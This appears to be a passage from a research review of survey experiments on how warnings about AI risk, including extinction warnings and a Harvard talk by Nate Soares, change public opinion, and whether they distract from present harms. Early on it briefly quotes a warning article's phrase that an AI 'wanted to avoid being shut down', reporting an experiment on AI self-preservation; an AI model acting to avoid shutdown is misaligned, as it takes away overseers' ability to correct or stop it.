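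Asking new questions in the second survey makes the purpose of a study harder to guess, but researchers then need a group that doesn't read the warnings to show how the new questions themselves change the scores. Hou and colleagues had such groups but judged the warnings only by the change among people who read them.

Neutral packets, such as an explanation of film recommendations, don't remove demand effects, because only people who read three alarming articles can guess that the researchers expect alarm. But these readers didn't, on average, also give gloomier answers about jobs, as they might have if they were simply trying to please the researchers, which is somewhat reassuring.

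In the main experiment, 718 people read a neutral packet that either did or didn't describe AI in human terms. The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers.

They conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but replacing whole articles is a much bigger change than editing phrases. No one read the warnings in two styles either, so "the AI wanted to avoid being shut down" could still frighten people more than a more detached account of the same experiment.

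Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and counted the human terms in their descriptions. They report strong evidence that these terms became more common after the warnings. However, their Bayes factor is 2.67, just short of moderate evidence by their own standard.

### A talk at Harvard

About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI threatens human survival, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his case with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for another 35, and then took questions. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed than earlier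 kinds of AI to interpret human values. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study together.

Of those who came, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. The main results come from the 89 people who did both. About half of them worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates. Eighty-two percent had already heard at least a moderate amount about the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

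They were also worried before Soares began, putting the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent to a similar question. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may account for some of the difference. Much of the rest probably reflects who chooses to attend a talk about a book with that title. The study is therefore weak evidence of how people with no interest in the subject would respond.

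After the event, the average estimate was 56.9 percent. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the effect look three times as large as the change in the average does. The median rose that much because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The 61 percent who didn't move is close to the share in the AI Impacts poll, where people read only a short argument.

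Almost everyone already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17 to 28 percent.

The results may overstate how persuasive the talk was, because 40 people answered only the first survey, and those whom Soares failed to convince may have been likelier to leave early or ignore the second. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The 40 would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 points to cancel the rise, which seems unlikely. Nobody knows what the roughly 50 people who skipped the first survey thought before the talk.

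The effect of social pressure is harder to measure. The audience had spent an hour listening to a speaker who believes that AI will probably kill everyone, and then saw the same questions again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, and that anonymous polling reduces this pressure without removing it. They could have reduced part of the problem by randomly assigning half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only after it. Nobody would then have had an earlier answer to revise, though the second group would still have known what the speaker hoped to hear.

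The effect varied with how much people had heard before. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this if arguments mainly persuade people who haven't heard them before. The four groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk eye-opening might have decided that they had known only a little beforehand, and people who heard nothing surprising might have decided that they had known a great deal. That would produce some of the same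 pattern even if familiarity made no difference.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from the objections raised in the conversation. But only two of the ten lowered their estimates, so there may be no real effect to explain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a slight shift in the opposite direction among the AI experts it surveyed. After reading their assigned articles, they were a little more likely to say that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and a little less likely to say that people overstate them, but these changes were also too small to be conclusive.

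## Whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

Critics of extinction warnings think that talk of extinction draws concern away from AI's present harms, meaning those it causes now or soon, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. The experiments that test it on the public involved 10,800 people, far more than any of the before-and-after tests, and found little sign of distraction. But much of the critics' argument is about newspapers, governments and funders, which these experiments didn't study.

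### What the critics argue

The worry that extinction warnings distract from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to earlier concerns that misguided fears about AI could divert resources, and cite a 2016 article. It became much more prominent in spring 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded by urging people to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told a newspaper in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now," as quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments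 Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that extinction might get disproportionate attention because books about superintelligence contain vivid thought experiments. These make the subject easy to talk about, whether or not it poses the greatest risk.

Some critics add that the distraction suits the industry. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and competition between nations, and so weakens the case for regulating AI companies. It also objects that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff for the similar charge that stories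 of a superintelligent takeover divert the public and regulators from the growing concentration of economic and computing power.

Critics also disagree about what people should focus on instead. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement, compares extinction from AI with problems unrelated to AI, including the war in Ukraine and climate change. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* contrasts the fears of wealthy people in the global North with harms in poorer countries, such as misinformation in Kenya.

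### The public, the news and governments

These arguments combine several claims that could be true or false separately. People who hear about extinction may worry less about bias. Editors may run stories about extinction in place of stories about bias. Governments and foundations may put their limited time and money into preventing an AI takeover instead of, say, policing biased hiring software. A parliament could neglect bias even if voters cared about it as much as before, so evidence about voters can't show whether extinction warnings change what parliaments do.

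Extinction does not dominate news coverage of AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the negative effects of AI described in 16,312 articles and sort those effects by type. One article could count toward several types.

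| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as economic harm and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risks. The model put about 15 percent of a test sample in a plainly wrong category, but errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the gap between existential and societal risks.

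These totals are weaker evidence about displacement because they don't show whether stories about bias became rarer in spring 2023, when stories about extinction became common. They also count a front-page story the same as a short item on an inside page. Worldwide totals can hide differences between countries, which *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports for every type of risk except privacy and security.

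Many of the critics worry most about how the warnings affect governments. A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue in *AI going rogue?* (2025) that speculation about existential risk hinders regulation of AI's current harms.

Swoboda and colleagues examined this part of the argument most closely. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for limits on advanced AI. They listed four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives who argue for self-regulation dominate policy debates, it helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it,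 and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives have also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played down the risks. The Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite continued funding for AI ethics organizations, and search data in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew.

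The trends in laws, grants and searches are good evidence that governments and funders didn't abandon present harms. But they can't rule out that governments and funders would have done more about those harms if nobody had been talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a policymaker worried about bias might prioritize cleaning AI training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

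*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 18 reports that AI committees in American states had published. The reports consistently emphasized AI's benefits over its risks, and their discussions of risks tended to be cursory. If something kept these committees from examining present harms more closely, it was probably the promise of AI rather than fear of extinction.

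### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings reduce the public's concern about present harms. In 2024, they ran three preregistered experiments on Prolific, using different participants in each and balancing every sample for gender and political ideology. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

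Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate dangers, or about its benefits. Each of these groups saw five headlines with their opening text, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times. This kept differences in style and political slant from being mistaken for effects of the content.

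In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later decided that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

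The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted P-values correct for the large number of tests in the three studies, which had 69 preregistered hypotheses in total.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risks** | | | | | |
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48* | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.07 to 0.43* | 0.01 |
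| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| **Present harms** | | | | | |
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31* | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13* | 0.051 |
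| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The intervals are approximate and follow from the estimates and unadjusted P-values that Hoes and Gilardi report. In the last row, for example, the unadjusted P-value is 0.45, which puts the estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero. The calculation is then

$$\text{standard error}\approx\frac{0.11}{0.76}\approx 0.15,\qquad \text{interval}\approx 0.11\pm 1.96\times 0.15.$$

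An asterisk marks rows where the unadjusted P-value rounds to 0.00. The true interval in those rows is probably narrower than the one in the table.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On the five-point scale, the increase was 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. The result on the ten-point scale was weaker and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment for multiple tests.

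The same headlines didn't consistently lower ratings of present harms. Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, although only the Study 1 estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero after the adjustment. Participants in Study 3, even those who had just read about extinction, also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

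Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the critics' argument. Reading the extinction headlines may have made present harms, such as those from a biased algorithm, seem less serious, although people in the same study rated present harms as slightly more likely.

Hoes and Gilardi asked about impact again in Study 3, with a larger sample, and found no fall. The results of the two studies differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one statement about present harms, while participants in Study 3 rated them all. Either difference could have affected the results. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of 0.15 to 0.2 points, about 2 percent of the scale. The margin of error is about 0.2 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

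Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, praised the article and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared. He distinguished the worry about individuals' opinions from the worry about advocacy groups' influence on policy, and thought events had supported neither. In his view, AI safety groups and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

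### What the experiments could have missed

Participants could rate every harm highly because rating one higher didn't require rating another lower. The impact ratings suggest that many did something like this. On average, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and that of AI's benefits. Someone who compared human extinction directly with a biased algorithm probably wouldn't call them equally significant. More likely, people judged each statement on its own and gave a high number to anything that sounded important.

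Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis, a statistical test of which answers tend to go together, and found that ratings of existential risks and present harms formed separate groups. People weren't simply expressing one overall opinion of AI. This only partly answers the question, because someone can hold separate opinions about two harms but have time to campaign against only one. Studies that make people rank harms against each other are a better test of whether one displaces another. Studies 1 and 2 included rankings, but the main article reports only the ratings.

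The questions also didn't measure worry. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes participants as "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes, but they actually reported that present harms were more likely and about equally significant. Those beliefs would be good reasons to worry more about present harms, though they don't show that participants did.

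The samples were large enough to detect a substantial displacement. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error, which for likelihood and impact in Study 3 is about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The intervals make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely in that study. The capability question, on a five-point scale, was more sensitive and could reliably detect a fall of 0.14 points, a little over half the amount by which the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe. If fear of extinction had reduced concern about present harms by an equal amount, Hoes and Gilardi would very probably have seen it, but they could easily have missed a loss a quarter as large.

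A small drop in concern about present harms could matter if it grows over years of coverage. Participants read five headlines once, in 2024. By then, extinction had been prominent in the news for more than a year, which may already have distracted the control group too. Repeated exposure could also weaken the effect if people get used to the warnings.

The control group read no news about AI, so comparing it with the group that read extinction headlines also doesn't show the effect of replacing one story with another. In a newspaper, a story about extinction takes space that could have gone to a story about bias. If headlines about bias increase concern about bias, readers who see extinction headlines instead miss that increase, even if the extinction headlines don't themselves reduce that concern. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms would come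 closer to testing the critics' complaint. The experiments included both groups, but the article doesn't report this comparison or whether the headlines about present harms reduced concern about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that worries about alarmist coverage "may be exaggerated," and Hoes told the university that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that extinction warnings make individuals less concerned about present harms, but leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Officials could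 therefore overlook those harms even if people still rate them as serious.

### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have studied a similar question for much longer. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. She used this idea, the finite pool of worry, to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and researchers later applied it to climate change. After the 2008 recession, Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh separately reported early evidence that economic fears had displaced concern about the climate.

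The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test, because it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry within weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 British residents about climate change in April 2019, and 1,858 of the same people again in June 2020, three months into lockdown.

Opinions had changed little. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not differ significantly, and the average for the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family," fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. For the future of the UK, people chose the two almost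 equally often.

Like Hoes and Gilardi, Evensen and colleagues mostly asked what people believed, not how worried they felt. They also had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic over those 14 months. School climate strikes and the Australian wildfires during the same period could have offset some of the pandemic's effect.

Evensen and colleagues also counted words in nearly 124 million British tweets. The share that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the following months, but people considered climate change about as serious as before.

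Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry directly and found the same split between attention and worry in data from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Weber was one of the researchers, and the study is some of the best evidence against her own hypothesis. The researchers suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention instead.

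*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier poster on the project, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When people became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to become more worried about climate change. The researchers summed this up as "worry begets worry." Some people saw the two threats as similar, but that didn't fully explain the pattern.

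This distinction helps explain some conflicting results. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* interprets a fall in tweets about climate change during the pandemic as support for Weber's hypothesis. But tweets show what people talk about, and both other teams found that people can talk less about a threat without taking it less seriously.

Other evidence is mixed on whether worries compete. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which some Europeans read about climate change alone and others read messages that also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression. Mentioning the other crises reduced support for climate policies. A similar experiment in Germany found that the war in Ukraine didn't reduce people's willingness to support climate action. The Genschel result matters for AI because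 Hoes and Gilardi's article reports no results for policy support. An extinction warning might leave people's views of bias unchanged but make them less willing to back a law against it.

The pandemic and climate change are also less closely related than two dangers of the same technology. On Twitter and in the news, attention to COVID-19 displaced attention to climate change and terrorism, but attention to unemployment and the economy rose with it, which makes sense because the pandemic was putting people out of work. A story about AI and extinction could likewise turn readers' and reporters' attention to AI's effects on jobs, since a system capable of taking over the world could presumably also do most people's work. Extinction is less closely linked to biased hiring software, so attention to bias may be easier to displace.

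## News articles on AI's risks and on its benefits

In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen randomly assigned American adults to read a 405-word article on AI's risks, a 426-word article on its benefits, or only a definition of AI. They published the results in *Science Communication* in 2025. The risk article covered more ordinary dangers than Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines, which raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 6 or 7 percent of the scale. It had about twice that effect on a broader question.

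*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), by the same researchers, appears to describe the same survey. It had 1,330 participants from a commercial panel, matched to the census by age, gender, education, region and race. All read a definition of AI as "the ability of computers to learn and act like humans."

### What the two articles changed

Readers of the risk article rated AI's impact 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read only the definition, while readers of the benefit article rated it 0.40 points higher. The 0.80-point drop is about an eighth of the scale's range, roughly the effect Hou and colleagues found with seven or eight pages of warnings.

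Support for regulating AI rose by only 0.21 points after the risk article, about a quarter of the change in beliefs. Climate researchers see a similar gap between belief and policy support when they test consensus messages. Part of the reason here may be that many Americans already wanted regulation. In early 2026, 65 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and an article can't do much to raise support among people who already strongly favor a policy.

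The smaller effects are also less certain. If each group had about 440 people and the answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 0.2 points. The effects on beliefs are well above that margin, but the effect on regulation is about equal to it.

The text of the published article also mistakenly gives the same two coefficients for two different outcomes, and the group sizes don't add up to the stated total. The numbers are worth checking against the article's figures and appendix before reusing them.

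The article on AI's risks changed people's ratings twice as much as the article on its benefits. But the control group read no article, so part of each difference may come from reading about AI at all. If reading anything about AI lowers ratings by 0.20 points, and the alarming and hopeful content had equal and opposite effects of 0.60 points, the results would be the same: a drop of 0.80 points and a rise of 0.40. A control group that read a neutral article about AI would have settled this.

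The risk article was mostly about lost jobs, surveillance, errors and education. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen discuss similar concerns at the start of their other paper: accountants and lawyers losing work, hospitals using AI tools that companies haven't tested enough, police relying on facial recognition, and students no longer learning to write. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short article about familiar harms can change people's overall view of AI, but weak evidence about extinction warnings, where readers would have to accept something much further from their experience.

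### Trust in science

The risk article also lowered trust in science by 0.22 points, about as much as it raised support for regulation. This could be a problem for anyone who relies on scientists to deliver warnings, because the warnings might make people less willing to believe scientists afterward.

How serious the problem is depends on what the question measured. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* defines trust in science as a belief about its effects on society: whether science can overcome almost any problem, or whether it creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. If the experiment used the same measure, the fall is unsurprising. Someone who has just read about the unintended consequences of AI has a fresh example of science creating new problems, and can report lower trust on this measure without thinking that scientists are dishonest or incompetent.

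Americans separate these judgments when they rate AI scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples to rate AI scientists and scientists in general on five-point scales, where higher scores are more favorable. The table gives the February 2025 results.

| Rating | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
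|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 |

People thought AI scientists were nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. Overall ratings of scientists in general didn't change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025, a year with plenty of alarming news about AI. Any damage this news did to trust in science as a whole was too small or too brief for Walter and colleagues to detect. The news may mainly reduce trust in AI researchers, who are the people best placed to warn about AI's risks.

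Trust also fell in the climate experiments. For *Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2020), Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland gave 1,915 people messages about climate change, some of which recommended changes in personal behavior. Those recommendations lowered trust in climate scientists, regardless of who gave them, and made people less willing to reduce their own emissions. People probably resented being told how to live. Warnings about AI rarely ask readers to give up much, so campaigners may be able to avoid that reaction.

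### One sentence in 2020

Four years earlier, a much shorter warning had barely changed opinion. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read only a definition of AI. A second group also read a sentence saying that some people think AI is dangerous and disruptive and "could spell the end of humanity." A third read the definition and a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and a fourth read the definition and both sentences. The researchers averaged answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, into a score from 0 to 4, where higher scores meant more support for AI.

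The warning lowered support from 2.50 to 2.41. The margin of error is about 0.12 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 0.2 points. The hopeful sentence raised support by 0.09 points, also not a statistically significant change. The only statistically significant difference was between the hopeful and alarming groups.

Some participants also saw pictures. Images of Skynet and Ultron, murderous AIs from popular films, had no clear effect by themselves, but the group that saw them with the warning had the lowest average, 2.22. The group that saw the hopeful sentence with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri had the highest, 2.70. With 16 combinations of text and image and about 120 people in each, the highest and lowest averages would usually differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone. The combination of words and pictures probably had an effect, but one smaller than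 the observed gap of 0.48 points.

Bingaman and colleagues think the effects were small partly because the messages were so short. The 2020 warning had 18 words, while the 2024 article had 405. But a 2022 experiment suggests that a short message can have a larger effect. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) showed Americans real tweets about AI image generators. In one 24-word tweet, an artist wrote of being "extremely concerned" after seeing AI images that looked entirely human-made. The tweet lowered support for AI art by 0.28 points on the same kind of scale, three times as much as the 2020 warning. The margins of error overlap, and the tweet also contained four pictures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

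The tweet was about a specific harm to identifiable people, while the 2020 sentence was about dangers in general. Research on nanotechnology, which Bingaman and colleagues cite, suggests that messages have more effect when they describe particular risks to individuals. The tweet's readers may also have lacked firm views on the subject. Across the whole survey, 45 percent neither supported nor opposed the development of AI art generators.

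The number of arguments in an article could affect readers' worry separately from its length. An article that covers jobs, surveillance, medical errors and schools gives a nurse, a parent and an accountant different reasons to worry, while a sentence that ends with human extinction gives little to someone who finds extinction far-fetched. No one has tested this by giving people articles of equal length that make either one argument or four.

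The effect of the date is harder to assess because so much changed between the experiments. The March 2020 participants answered questions about AI in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Many probably knew AI mainly from voice assistants and films. In another national survey, Brewer and others found that Americans asked for their thoughts on AI already mentioned both hopeful and alarming ideas, so the sentences may have told participants little that was new. By May 2024, readers could connect a warning about schools or office jobs with software they had used that week.

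Familiarity could also make people harder to persuade, as it seemed to at the Harvard talk, but most of the experiments that tested for this pattern among their participants didn't find it. The tweets had much the same effect on people who followed technology news closely as on people who didn't. In a much larger study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of political statements didn't differ significantly with what people knew about AI. These experiments compared individuals in one year rather than tracking the whole public over four, but their results count against familiarity as the main explanation.

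Different questions may explain much of the contrast between 2020 and 2024. The 0.80-point drop in 2024 was in beliefs about AI's impact, which was the subject of the risk article. The 2020 survey asked whether people supported developing, funding or banning AI. The closest outcome in 2024 is support for regulation, which rose by 0.21 points, or about 3.5 percent of its scale. The sentence used in 2020 shifted answers by about 2 percent of their scale, so an article more than 20 times as long may have had only a slightly larger effect on policy views.

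Public opinion has changed again since 2024. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 survey, 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42 percent expected a negative one. So the same risk article would probably have less effect today.

### Warnings and good news together

Participants in the 2024 experiment read only one side of the argument. Outside a survey, people may hear about lost jobs and a new cancer test on the same day. Climate researchers have criticized their own field for ignoring such competing messages. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2015) pointed out that earlier tests of climate frames had left out the organized denial that Americans encounter in the media, and so may have exaggerated the frames' effects. A researcher who had run such tests acknowledges the same problem in *Sciences, Publics, Politics*,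 published in Issues in Science and Technology.

Three experiments on AI have included a message that gave both sides. Bingaman and colleagues showed one group a sentence for each side, in random order. Brewer and colleagues used a New York Times tweet about an AI-made picture that had won an art prize, which included artists' complaints and the winner's defense.

In the third study, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician or no statement. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one made both predictions and both promises. The main policy question was whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation.

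For each study, the table compares the effect of the two-sided message with the sum of the effects of the one-sided messages. All effects are measured relative to people who saw no message. For AI art, the warning is the worried artist's tweet.

| Outcome | Good news alone | Warning alone | Sum | Both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI, 2020 (0–4) | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
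| Support for AI art, 2022 (0–4) | +0.23 | −0.28 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Want politicians to intervene, 2024 (percentage points) | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +4.0 |

In all three, the effect of the two-sided message was roughly the sum of the effects of the good news and the warning. The two canceled out when they were about equally strong, and some of the warning's effect remained when it was stronger. By this rule, someone who read both articles in the 2024 experiment would have ended up about 0.40 points more negative about AI than someone who read neither.

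That is a guess, because the evidence for the rule is weak. The effects in 2020 were so small that there was almost nothing to cancel, and the two-sided tweet was about a different story from the one-sided tweets. The balanced politician's result has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so it also fits the idea that people average the two sides instead of adding them. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, which made them think about it harder than most people think about a politician's speech.

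A two-sided message may also make people less inclined to act. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention but reduced the share of people willing to sign any of three petitions about AI by 3.5 percentage points. The optimistic statement reduced that share by 3 points, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect on it. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this is one reason politicians have been slow to campaign on AI.

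Two German experiments from August 2025 show that a little reassurance may be enough to offset a warning. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risks, such as harm to patients and unclear accountability. The researchers also varied whether the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither. They asked participants about their trust in AI and willingness to use it, but not about regulation.

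The paper reports that the progress version increased trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the risk version, but this figure applies only to articles with the plain description of the chatbot. The effects for the other descriptions can be calculated from the paper's interaction terms. The table shows how much higher trust was with the progress version than with the risk version for someone with average AI competence, a measure that combines attitudes, knowledge and use.

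| Outcome | Plain description | Warm and empathetic | Precise and objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.43 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Credibility | +0.27 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Usefulness | +0.35 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Intention to use | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.19 |

Averaged over the three descriptions of the chatbot, trust was about 0.14 points higher with the progress article than with the risk article. The difference disappeared when the chatbot sounded kind or precise, because those descriptions raised trust among people who read about risks. Among those readers, calling the chatbot precise and objective increased trust by 0.48 points, slightly more than switching to the progress article did without either description. Silva Luna and colleagues think such descriptions reassure worried readers and are redundant for those who have already read good news. In effect, the risk article with a flattering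 description was a two-sided message. Every participant read one article or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the progress article raised trust or the risk article lowered it.

In the second experiment, 868 other people read an article about AI and labor shortages, again stressing either progress or risk, and then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Those who had read about risks were more afraid of AI right after the article. But after they used the chatbot, they trusted it only 0.11 points less than the others did, well within the margin of error. A few minutes of helpful answers may have reassured them, or they may have seen no connection between a chatbot that explained brain implants and a warning about jobs. Either way, their fear of AI in general had little effect on their trust in the chatbot. None of these experiments tested a rebuttal that arrives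 days after the warning, which is how most people would encounter one.

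## The same message from a scientist and from a journalist

Bad news about AI's electricity use lowered Americans' ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 28.4 points when the text cited a scientist and by 30.4 points when it cited a news article, on a scale from −100 to 100. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 2,142 people to read good or bad news from one of the two messengers, or to read nothing. Good news raised the ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 points when it came from a journalist. Ratings therefore differed by about 50 points between good and bad news, but by about 2 points at most between messengers.

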